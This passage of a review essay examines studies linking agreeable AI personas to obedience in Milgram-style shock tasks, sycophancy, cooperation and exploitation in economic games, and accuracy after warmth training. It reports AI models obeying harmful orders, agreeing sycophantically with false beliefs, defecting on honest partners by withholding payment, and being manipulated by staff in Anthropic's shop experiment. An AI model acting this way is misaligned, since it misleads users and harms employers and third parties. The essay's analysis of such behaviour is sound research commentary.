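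Much of this restraint disappeared when the researchers deleted the models' comments from the conversation history and kept only the record of presses and refusals. DeepSeek-V3 then pressed the last button in 18 of 30 trials. Its earlier objections seem to have helped it resist. Developers of AI agents often trim histories in this way to save money. Some refusals also failed because they weren't in the required format. The software discarded them and asked again, and the model sometimes complied the second time.

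A University of Haifa team found much higher obedience. In Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes 80 runs with agents based on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The agent went to 450 volts in 79% of the runs. If a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. Yet Kimi-K2.5 never pressed the last button in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's 240 trials of it, which suggests that the procedure, and perhaps the instruction to imagine being human, made a large difference.

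The agents in the Haifa study also rated the stronger shocks as less moral when asked afterwards. Pihlakas and Dagohoy likewise saw models express distress and continue. If a model can recognise that an act is wrong and still do it, its agreement with questionnaire items about sympathy doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

An agent's place in a hierarchy may also affect whether it obeys harmful orders, and an AI assistant is nearly always in something like the junior role. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports an experiment in which language models played pairs such as managers and employees. Models in the junior role were easier to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests from their superiors.

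### From people to assistants

Predictions about the stories based on the French result would have been wrong in all three models, for both agreeableness and conscientiousness. But in a bargaining game from the same paper, agreeable characters responded in the same direction as agreeable people. Human findings carry over only sometimes, and we can't tell from a trait's name when they will. The argument that agreeable assistants will obey harmful orders because agreeable people do therefore fails as it stands.

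The two results may not contradict each other, though. Agreeableness varied little among the people in the game-show study, with a standard deviation of only half a point, while the characters in the stories were either extremely disagreeable or extremely agreeable. This difference could produce opposite results if the characters differed mainly in kindness and the people mainly in how readily they gave way. The researchers tested only the two extremes, to save money, so we don't know whether a slightly more agreeable teacher would stop sooner or later than an ordinary one.

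That gap matters because commercial assistants, like the people, probably differ modestly. The stories are good evidence that an instruction to be extremely kind can protect a victim the model is writing about, but poor evidence that the assistant that scored 4.4 on a questionnaire is safer than the one that scored 4.1.

A more useful experiment would score a range of default assistants on separate facets of agreeableness, then put each in the role of teacher and record where it stops. It would need many more models than the 11 Pihlakas and Dagohoy had. With 11 models, a correlation must be about 0.6 to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the correlation in the game-show study.

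## Whether agreeable personas are more sycophantic

In the Milgram stories, kindness to the learner gave agreeable teachers a reason to resist the experimenter. An assistant usually has no such reason when a user only wants support for an opinion, so any tendency of agreeable characters to give in should be easier to see. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* tested this with nearly 18 million queries to 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

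### Agreeable characters agree more

The researchers put every model through the same procedure:

1. The model scores each of the 275 characters on trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, with ten statements for each facet. The researchers rescale the total to run from 0 to 1.
2. The model plays each character and responds to 4,950 prompts, 150 on each of 33 topics. In every prompt a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. One user, for example, wants schools to abolish grades because they cause stress.
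3. The model must open its reply by agreeing, disagreeing, partially agreeing or partially disagreeing. Software scores agreement as 1, disagreement as 0 and either partial answer as 0.5. The average is the character's sycophancy rate.
4. The model also answers every prompt as a generic assistant, which gives its default rate.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters had higher sycophancy rates. For each model, the table gives the correlation, the default sycophancy rate, and the average rates for the less agreeable and more agreeable halves of the characters.

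| Model | Correlation | Default assistant | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
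| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Agreeableness and sycophancy can be highly correlated even when sycophancy rises only slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation is 0.87, and the average sycophancy score rises from 0.01 in the less agreeable half of the characters to 0.09 in the more agreeable half. Mistral 7B shows the same difference with a much lower correlation. Llama's correlation drops to 0.58 when calculated from the characters' ranks, so a minority of very agreeable characters probably accounts for much of the 0.87.

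Three of the four exceptions are weak evidence against the link. Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B gave all the characters similar agreeableness scores, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.09, compared with about 0.2 in most of the other models. A model that scores ruthless and gentle characters almost the same is unlikely to play them differently. GPT-OSS 20B, the fourth exception, did score them differently, and its more agreeable characters were slightly less sycophantic. The paper suggests that larger models may resist the effect, but this is only one model, and the more and less agreeable halves of its characters differ in sycophancy by less than 0.02.

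The abstract of *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* gives the largest effect size as 2.33, and the figure was still there when the ACL conference published the paper in July 2026. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. The introduction attributes the 2.33 to SmolLM3, but the tables give that model 0.46, and their largest value is 1.28, for OLMo 3. The tables are easier to believe because SmolLM3's two halves differ by 0.05 and the standard deviation of its rates is 0.12, which makes d about 0.4. A d of 2.33 would need a difference of nearly 0.3.

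### The default assistant agrees more still

In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters was less sycophantic than the default assistant. Llama's characters averaged 0.05 overall for sycophancy, compared with 0.36 for Llama without a character.

This isn't because the default assistant is more agreeable than any of the characters. The straight line that best fits Llama's results is:

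Sycophancy rate = −0.11 + 0.35 × agreeableness

A character with the maximum agreeableness of 1 would have a predicted rate of 0.24, well below the default assistant's 0.36. The researchers didn't score the default assistants on agreeableness, but Fitz and colleagues found a default score of 4.03 out of 5 for Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the family. That is about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, for which the line predicts a rate of 0.16. The default assistant agrees with users more than twice as often as that.

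The pattern is weaker in some models. OLMo 3's line reaches its default rate at an agreeableness of about 0.65, so some of its most agreeable characters were probably more sycophantic than the ordinary assistant.

The paper attributes this to the persona anchoring the model's behaviour. A simpler explanation may be that a private equity partner or a therapist has views on wealth or mental health, whereas a generic assistant has no stated opinion to set against the user's. The role also seems to matter. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found that when nine frontier models were given information about the user, models acting as advisers challenged users more, while models acting as social peers gave way more.

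So the correlation describes differences between characters and can't be applied to the assistant that people normally use. On these figures, a company that replaced Llama's default assistant with a kindly character would get less agreement with users' opinions, though a colder character would reduce it further.

### The Trait-Truthfulness Gap

The paper combines the two comparisons in a measure called the Trait-Truthfulness Gap:

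Gap = (persona rate − default rate) × (1 + agreeableness)

Llama's characters have an average agreeableness of 0.46, so its averages give (0.05 − 0.36) × 1.46, or about −0.45. The paper reports −0.43. The difference arises partly because the researchers calculated the gap for each character before averaging, and the characters with the largest multipliers tended to be closer to the default rate.

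Agreeableness lies between 0 and 1, so the second bracket lies between 1 and 2. It can at most double the gap and cannot change its sign, which depends only on whether the character agrees with users more or less than the default assistant does.

The multiplier can even make a more agreeable character look less sycophantic than another with the same sycophancy rate. For example, two hypothetical Llama characters could both have a sycophancy rate of 0.05, but one an agreeableness of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Their gaps would be −0.31 × 1.2 = −0.37 and −0.31 × 1.8 = −0.56. The paper calls values below −0.1 the truthful zone, so the more agreeable character counts as further inside it. When characters are more sycophantic than the default, as most are in Gemma 3 1B, the multiplier makes the agreeable ones look more sycophantic. In both cases the formula itself produces the effect of agreeableness,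 so the gap is not evidence that agreeableness amplifies anything.

The zone names are also too strong. About 99% of Llama's characters fall in the "truthful" zone and 95% of Gemma's in the "deceptive" one, but the prompts are about opinions, and rejecting more opinions doesn't make a character more truthful. Reporting only the difference between the persona rate and the default rate would have been clearer.

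### When agreement is sycophantic

A character who says that schools should abolish grades may believe it or may just be trying to please the user, and a single reply doesn't reveal which. It would help to use mirrored prompts, in which one user says that schools should abolish grades and another says that they should keep them. A character that agrees with both is following the user. The benchmark, as the paper describes it, has no such pairs.

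The distinction seems to exist inside models too. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that researchers could separately raise or lower sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise in three models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. A score based on the word "agree" combines sycophantic and genuine agreement and misses the praise.

For some prompts, kindness is a reason to disagree. In one, the user says that people who talk about their mental health at work are looking for attention. A sympathetic therapist ought to object to that, while a callous executive might not. The 33 topics also include illegal activities and users seeking revenge, where agreement could do harm. The paper's tables pool all the topics, so they don't show whether agreeable characters disagreed with the user when someone else might get hurt.

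Scoring by the opening word can mistake a habit of saying yes for sycophancy, because every user asks for agreement. That may be all that happened with Qwen 3 0.6B, which agreed with everything. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes the same confusion in a model made very sycophantic by altering its internal activations. The model leaned towards answering "Agree" even where pleasing the user meant disagreeing with a statement.

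The required format also loses the difference between "partially agree" and "partially disagree", which both score 0.5. If a reply doesn't start with one of the four phrases, the software searches the whole text for keywords, and it drops replies that contain none. The paper refers to a comparison with human judgements in an appendix, but the appendix only explains the scoring. Such errors would probably weaken the correlations rather than create them, since the same software scored every character. They are a bigger problem for the comparison with the default assistant, whose replies may be phrased differently.

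The character descriptions partly determine the result. A model that plays an accommodating mediator and then accommodates the user has followed its instructions. For other characters, the link to sycophancy is less obvious. The disagreeable examples include a private equity partner who strips companies of their assets and a pharmaceutical executive who defends high drug prices. The agreeable ones include a monk who prays for the relief of suffering and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. These characters differ more in their concern for others than in how easily they give way. They also differ in their opinions, and the executive would reject a complaint about drug prices even if he were good-natured.

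Facet scores could show whether kindness or yielding goes with sycophancy. The models answered ten items on each of the four facets, so the researchers could have calculated these scores, but the paper reports only the total. If cooperation and trust accounted for the correlation, but altruism and sympathy did not, the case for separating kind from yielding facets would be much stronger. If all four predicted sycophancy equally well, kindness would look less protective than the argument assumes.

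### Sycophancy as a combination of traits

Another approach looks for the traits inside the model. The 2025 paper by Jain and colleagues, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, starts from the idea that a trait corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of contrasting prompts for each of the six HEXACO traits and another 200 for sycophancy. They ran the high and low versions through the model, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted:

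Trait direction = average activations (high) − average activations (low)

They then compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when opposite. Suppose a model had only two activations. If agreeable prompts averaged (3, 1) and disagreeable ones (1, 0), the agreeableness direction would be the difference, (2, 1). If the sycophancy direction were (1, 2), the cosine similarity would be (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

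In four small models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, sycophancy was most similar to extraversion, not agreeableness. It had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It was also notably similar to honesty-humility, which is surprising because flattery is associated with low levels of that trait. The researchers suspect that modesty explains this similarity. A shared writing style could also produce such similarities, and they plan to use more varied prompts to reduce this effect. By contrast, in both samples from Rehani and colleagues, sycophancy as perceived by human readers correlated less strongly with extraversion (0.27 and 0.16) than with agreeableness.

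Beyond the similarities, the researchers offered proposals that they couldn't yet test, because they had built directions only for the six broad traits. The five combinations of narrower traits are sums of directions, such as flexibility plus sentimentality minus inquisitiveness. Adding that sum to a model's activations should make the model agree more, especially with emotional statements, and removing it should lead to polite disagreement.

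*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), a follow-up, reduced the five combinations to three and had Gemma 2 9B act them out in 948 situations involving social pressure. One persona agrees out of warmth, another to win approval and a third to avoid conflict. Each persona combines flexibility with traits from outside agreeableness. The approval-seeker, for instance, is also lively and insincere.

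All three personas were far more sycophantic than the neutral one. Their replies were hard to tell apart, and an AI judge identified the right condition only 58% of the time. Yet a simple classifier could tell them apart perfectly using the model's activations. Different instructions would produce different activations anyway, so the researchers repeated the test without personas, using situations that applied different kinds of pressure. The classifier was still right 97% of the time, although those situations also differed in wording.

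The neutral persona's activations were closest to the conflict-avoider's in 85% of comparisons. That would fit the idea that ordinary assistants' sycophancy comes from giving in rather than from seeking approval. But the neutral replies read more like the approval-seeker's, and the result comes from one model.

These experiments can't yet show that flexibility causes sycophancy, because all three recipes contain it. A persona that was flexible but also sincere and careful would be a better test. If it still abandoned correct answers, flexibility alone would be enough to cause sycophancy. The researchers also haven't shown that they can steer the model from one kind of sycophancy to another.

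### Steering larger models

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, by adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model ran. They took directions for roles from a public library. Skeptic, judge and devil's advocate are critical roles, while peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator are close to the yielding side of agreeableness, though nobody scored them on the trait.

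The test had 300 philosophical questions. Each gave the user's opinion and two possible answers, and the researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders. Using both orders matters because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. Without steering, Gemma sided with the user in about 60% of cases and Qwen in 84%.

Steering towards the critical roles reduced sycophancy in both models. The average reduction was 68% of that achieved by a direction built specifically to reduce sycophancy in Gemma, and 98% in Qwen. When steered towards the skeptic or the judge, Qwen still gave the right answer to all 16 factual claims the researchers tried, so it wasn't contradicting everything. Random directions also made Qwen less sycophantic, so some of its improvement may have come simply from disturbing the model.

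In Gemma, the peaceable roles raised the odds of the sycophantic answer only slightly, by about 3% on average, and the peacekeeper's effect was never significant. Qwen was a poor test because it had little room to become more sycophantic, the pacifist direction made it repeat itself, and the researchers ended up steering away from the other two roles. The Gemma result resembles that of the sycophancy test by Fitz and colleagues, where hostile personas had a much more consistent effect than agreeable ones. An ordinary assistant may already be about as accommodating as a peaceable role would make it.

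### Agreeable models in debates

The clearest effect of agreeableness in newer models comes from an experiment in which models argued with each other. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested teams of one stronger and two weaker models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. The teams debated 798 multiple-choice questions for four rounds, with the stronger model speaking last, and then took a majority vote. The researchers prompted one side to be high or low in agreeableness and kept its other four traits neutral.

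They measured influence on questions where the two sides disagreed before the debate and the team then chose one side's answer. With no personality prompts, the team chose the stronger model's answer on 58.8% of these questions and got 66.4% of all questions right. The table gives changes from these baselines in percentage points.

| Personality prompt | Stronger model's influence | Team accuracy |
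|---|---|---|
| Stronger model agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Stronger model disagreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Weaker models agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Weaker models disagreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |

The less agreeable side always gained influence. When the stronger model was agreeable, team accuracy fell to 61.3%, below the 62.3% that the stronger models scored alone. Extraversion had no such consistent effect. The stronger model lost some influence whether its extraversion was high or low, and the main difference was that extraverted models wrote more. An extraverted model may therefore sound like a flatterer without giving way more often.

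These questions have right answers, so the harm from yielding is measurable, unlike any harm from agreeing with an opinion. However, the models yielded to other models, not to users, and the prompts included instructions on how an agreeable or disagreeable debater behaves. When Xu and colleagues removed those instructions for one pair of models, the effects went in broadly the same direction.

Giving way harmed the team when the model that did so was more likely to be right, but agreeable weaker models did no harm. The stronger model could also be too firm. When it was disagreeable and the weaker models were agreeable, its influence rose to 71.4%, compared with 68.4% when only it had a personality prompt, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weaker models were sometimes right, and the team was now less likely to listen to them.

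## Trust, unfair offers and exploitation in games

The debating models gave in to teammates who had no reason to mislead them. In games with payoffs, the other player can profit by cheating, so these games are the clearest test of the trust facet.

### Two kinds of cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

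Repeating the game changes this, because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The table gives a player's total over ten rounds.

| Player's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a player who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
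| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat is conditional cooperation, because the player keeps cooperating only if the other player does. An unconditional cooperator cooperates regardless. The two behave identically with a fair partner, and both earn 30 points, but a cheat takes 50 points from the unconditional cooperator and only 14 from tit-for-tat. An average cooperation rate is therefore a poor measure of gullibility unless researchers report the rate for each opponent.

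### Telling a model how agreeable it is

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play this ten-round game against five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one played tit-for-tat. The fifth, grim trigger, cooperated until the model defected, then defected in every remaining round. Each model played each program 100 times per condition.

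The three models scored almost the same on agreeableness in the Big Five Inventory (4.24 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.27 for the other two), but they played differently. With no personality information in the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated more than the newer models with the opponent that always defected and the one that played randomly. GPT-5 often cooperated with friendly opponents until the last round and then defected, which earns 32 points against tit-for-tat instead of the 30 earned by cooperating throughout.

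The researchers then put each model's own five trait scores in the prompt, and cooperation rose. They plot most of the cooperation rates without giving the numbers, but their test statistics allow a rough comparison. Against the opponent that always defected, the increase was about 1.8 standard deviations for GPT-3.5-turbo, 4.5 for GPT-4o and only 0.4 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's figure may be so large partly because its play varied little, which makes the standard deviation small.

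Finally, the researchers replaced one score at a time with a 1 or a 5. Agreeableness had the strongest effect in every model. When it was 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with the program that always did. They therefore beat a harmless partner 50 points to 0, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the models showed no clearly exploitative behaviour.

When agreeableness was set to 5, GPT-4o cooperated still more with the constant defector. In the January preprint of the study, this setting gave GPT-4o its lowest average payoff of any personality. GPT-5 also cooperated more, but gave less away to opponents who didn't reciprocate.

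These prompts use numbers instead of words such as "immoral", which avoids a problem with the hostile persona that Fitz and colleagues used. But their effect is just as lopsided. A prompt with a 5 raises GPT-5's agreeableness by 0.73 points, while one with a 1 lowers it by 3.27.

### More honest and easier to cheat

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, altered the internal activations of Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, instead of its prompt. Payoffs were counted in years of prison. Without steering, the model never cooperated with a constant defector and always retaliated when a random player defected. After steering towards agreeableness, its median rate of cooperation with the constant defector was 44%, and retaliation against the random player fell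 to 25%.

The same steering made the model more honest. In a version where players announced a move before choosing, the ordinary model lied about its intentions 70% of the time. The agreeable model never lied to an altruistic opponent and lied 10% of the time to a selfish one. Two agreeable players served 60% fewer years in total than two ordinary ones, although agreeable players consistently fared badly on their individual sentences.

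The same adjustment therefore increased both straightforwardness, a kind facet of agreeableness, and willingness to tolerate cheating, a yielding one. This would be expected if the model had learned the two together. However, the result comes from only one small model under strong steering, and nobody tried to change honesty alone.

Models can also differ in gullibility without a personality prompt. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones died out. OpenAI's models, the newer of which was GPT-4o-mini, kept cooperating, a habit the researchers call "catastrophic in hostile environments". Claude 3 Haiku cooperated even more and forgave readily, yet it outperformed OpenAI's model head-to-head, so a high rate of cooperation evidently did not by itself make a model lose.

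### Discernment or selfishness?

GPT-5's restraint towards cheats could reflect good judgement or self-interest. Its last-round defections suggest some self-interest. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning ability made models less cooperative in public goods games, which set each player's interest against the group's. In *CoopEval* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 defected in nearly every social dilemma unless a mechanism such as repeated play or reputation gave them a reason to cooperate.

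The newest results come from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), which tested models in contracts between customers and suppliers. The models reciprocated defection in at least 89.5% of the relevant games, so partners who cheated rarely got away with it. But the models also cheated partners who kept their word. GPT-5.6-Sol earned the most and defected without provocation in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the goods.

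Gullibility isn't the main fault of models like these, and more agreeableness might help if it made them pay their bills. None of these three experiments tested that.

### Accepting an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder offered $1 can therefore either take the dollar and let the proposer keep $9, or leave both with nothing.

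The researchers behind *Assessing Social Alignment* had seven models play the responder at nine levels of agreeableness, with 50 runs for each combination of level and offer. To separate the effect of the persona from the size of the offer, they fitted this equation:

Acceptance = effect of the trait level + slope × offer + constant

The equation gives each of the nine levels its own effect, so the steps need not be equal or all go up. In every model, more agreeable personas generally accepted more unfair offers, as more agreeable people had in earlier research by Mehta. But acceptance rose at every step only in GPT-4. In GPT-4o-mini, for example, it didn't rise consistently between levels 5 and 7. A designer who raised an assistant's agreeableness by one level couldn't be sure whether it would accept more unfair offers or fewer.

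Agreeable personas accepted more unfair offers, as agreeable people do, but in the same paper's obedience stories, agreeable characters did the opposite of agreeable people. The difference may lie in who gets hurt. Accepting $1 hurts neither player, while rejecting it deprives the proposer of $9, so kindness and giving way both favour accepting. In the obedience stories, kindness to the learner conflicts with giving way to the experimenter. A model that took "agreeable" to mean "good to others" would produce both results. More open personas, however, accepted fewer unfair offers, whereas more open people accept more.

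Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a greedy responder would take the dollar too. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models personas at five levels of selfishness. Models with the least selfish persona proposed an even split of €40 in 91% of games, and those with the most selfish did so in 17%. When offered €8, the models accepted about 80% of the time whatever their persona, and only their stated reasons changed. The researchers conclude that the prompts altered what the models said without altering their motives. But kind and ruthless personas both have a reason to take €8, so we might expect similar acceptance rates even if the personas did change the models' motives.

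*Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* distinguishes two traits in people. It describes HEXACO honesty-humility as active cooperation, which means not exploiting someone when one could, and HEXACO agreeableness as reactive cooperation, which means continuing to cooperate with someone who has behaved badly. Zhao and colleagues cite work linking honesty-humility to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and HEXACO agreeableness to accepting unfair offers. Active cooperation is close to the kind facets and reactive cooperation to the yielding ones. GPT-5.6-Sol lacked active cooperation in the contract games, while GPT-4o showed too much reactive cooperation when told that its agreeableness was 5.

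### Does agreeable wording change results or only tone?

An agent usually negotiates with someone else's money. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) reports a simulated refund dispute in which highly agreeable buyers gave up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers conceded less than 10% for most of the dialogue. The agreeable buyers also reached agreement more often. Whether conceding more to reach a deal is good service depends on whether the customer deserved the full refund.

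Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) directly compared tone with results in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* They gave every agent in a team the same persona and had the teams write software, develop research ideas or bargain over a price. The disagreeable persona was "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on. Because these words might provoke hostility rather than just disagreeableness, the researchers added a neutrally worded version that was direct, candid, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy.

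The unkind wording changed the tone in all the teams. In coding teams, disagreements went from almost none to about half of all classified messages in three of the four models. One Claude Sonnet 4 agent called a teammate an incompetent fool. Yet the Claude teams completed 12.4 coding milestones on average, compared with 12.1 normally, and only Grok-3 did significantly worse. This may be because code has to meet formal requirements however rudely its writers talk. Research ideas don't have to meet such requirements, and GPT-4o's research milestones fell from 10.5 to 3.5. Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1 also completed fewer research milestones, but Claude did not. With the neutral wording, GPT-4o recovered to 8.9, so the nasty adjectives caused much of its drop.

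Bargaining showed the largest effects. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Default | Agreeable | Neutrally worded | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 71 | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18 | 26 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

The disagreeable agents still took part. Those using GPT-4o moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the usual 95%, but almost never accepted an offer. The researchers say that high agreeableness significantly changed only GPT-4o's bargaining results, but their figures suggest it significantly changed Claude's too, since the confidence intervals for 31% and 60% don't overlap.

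Disagreeable wording therefore changes results where success depends on agreement, while agreeable wording changes them mainly in bargaining. The bargaining result isn't evidence of exploitation, because the buyer and seller had the same persona and a deal may have suited both. A better test would pair an agreeable buyer with a ruthless seller and record the price.

A single disagreeable GPT-4o agent did less damage than a whole team of them, provided it was in the lead position. Research milestones were at 9.7 with the agent in the lead, but fell to 4.2 when it was in second place. The researchers present this as a pilot.

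### Facing a dishonest user

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude in charge of a small office shop, where staff tried to cheat it for fun. In the first phase, they talked the shopkeeper, called Claudius, into selling at a loss. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, handled honest customers much better, but the same "eagerness to please" still made Claudius an easy target. During a vote on a name for its new manager, one employee said that a whole section of the company backed one of the options. Claudius believed this without evidence and ended up announcing that an employee had become chief executive.

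The manager, another AI agent, was meant to make Claudius firmer. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates before quoting them helped more.

An assistant that cooperates conditionally, assuming good faith until the evidence suggests otherwise, can serve honest users well. Unconditional cooperation is a safety problem because a dishonest user or agent needs no skill to exploit it. A gullible player in the prisoner's dilemma loses its own points, but an assistant's mistakes harm its employer, its user or a third party.

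Tit-for-tat isn't a sufficient model for an assistant, however. It cooperates with every stranger on the first move, which loses only one point over ten rounds against a constant defector. But a man who falsely claims to be a landlord needs only one answer to get into a tenant's home. An assistant has to check requests like his before answering. If it catches a user lying, it should stop helping with the scheme, not cheat him in return.

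## Whether warmth can be trained without yielding

An assistant can, in principle, check a doubtful request and still be friendly about it. Whether models can learn to do this affects how to read a high agreeableness score. The score would be a warning if kindness and sycophancy always rose together in models, but it is only ambiguous if training can separate them. Agreeable personas tend to agree with users more, but this doesn't show whether the two traits can be separated, because a persona's description changes both together. Researchers can instead train a model to be warmer and then check what else has changed.

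### From "feeling" models to warm ones

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found an early sign of a link between warmth and yielding when models trained to fit the "feeling" types of the Myers-Briggs test proved easier to jailbreak. But extraverted and intuitive models were also easier to jailbreak, so the weakness wasn't specific to feeling. The researchers later shifted a model from feeling towards thinking by altering its activations, but they retested only its fairness, privacy and toxicity. Without repeating the jailbreaks, they couldn't show that the feeling trait caused the weakness.

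Later researchers dropped the personality types and trained for warmth directly. The main study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026), defines warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. This is a manner of speaking, not one of the kind facets of agreeableness. The study didn't include a personality questionnaire either, so its warm models are only a rough stand-in for agreeable ones.

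The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Sometimes the researchers added a personal remark or a wrong belief to a question. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it is London.

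The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals. The figures come from several analyses, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotional remark | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
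| A wrong belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

The average increase ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points across the four sets of plain questions, so the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points must refer to the worse conditions.

Warmth training made the models more sycophantic, but more than half of the gap in errors was there before the user had expressed any belief. Those errors can't come from giving way, because a plain trivia question contains no user belief to agree with. The training seems to have made the models less accurate on facts in general, and a user's mistake then led to more errors. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and tells them they are right.

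The warm models refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals did. They also scored about as well on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

### Is warmth to blame?

Further training can damage a model regardless of what it is trained on, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that neither the conversations nor the training itself caused the warm models' extra errors. The comparison doesn't fully isolate warmth, because the cold replies were also more direct, and directness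 may help a model answer correctly.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tried a different control. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, either with the original replies or with warm rewrites. These are the percentages of correct or safe answers:

| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
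|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Common misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Safe answers | 81 | 84 | 79 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| Common misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Safe answers | 93 | 87 | 89 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (small version)** | | | |
| Common misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| Trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| Safe answers | 90 | 89 | 86 |

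Training on the original replies lowered scores on common misconceptions as much as training on the warm ones, or slightly more. On trivia, the warm replies lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by four points more than the originals did, while DeepSeek scored higher with the warm replies. The share of safe answers fell by two to four points after warm training, which was not clearly better or worse than after training on the original replies.

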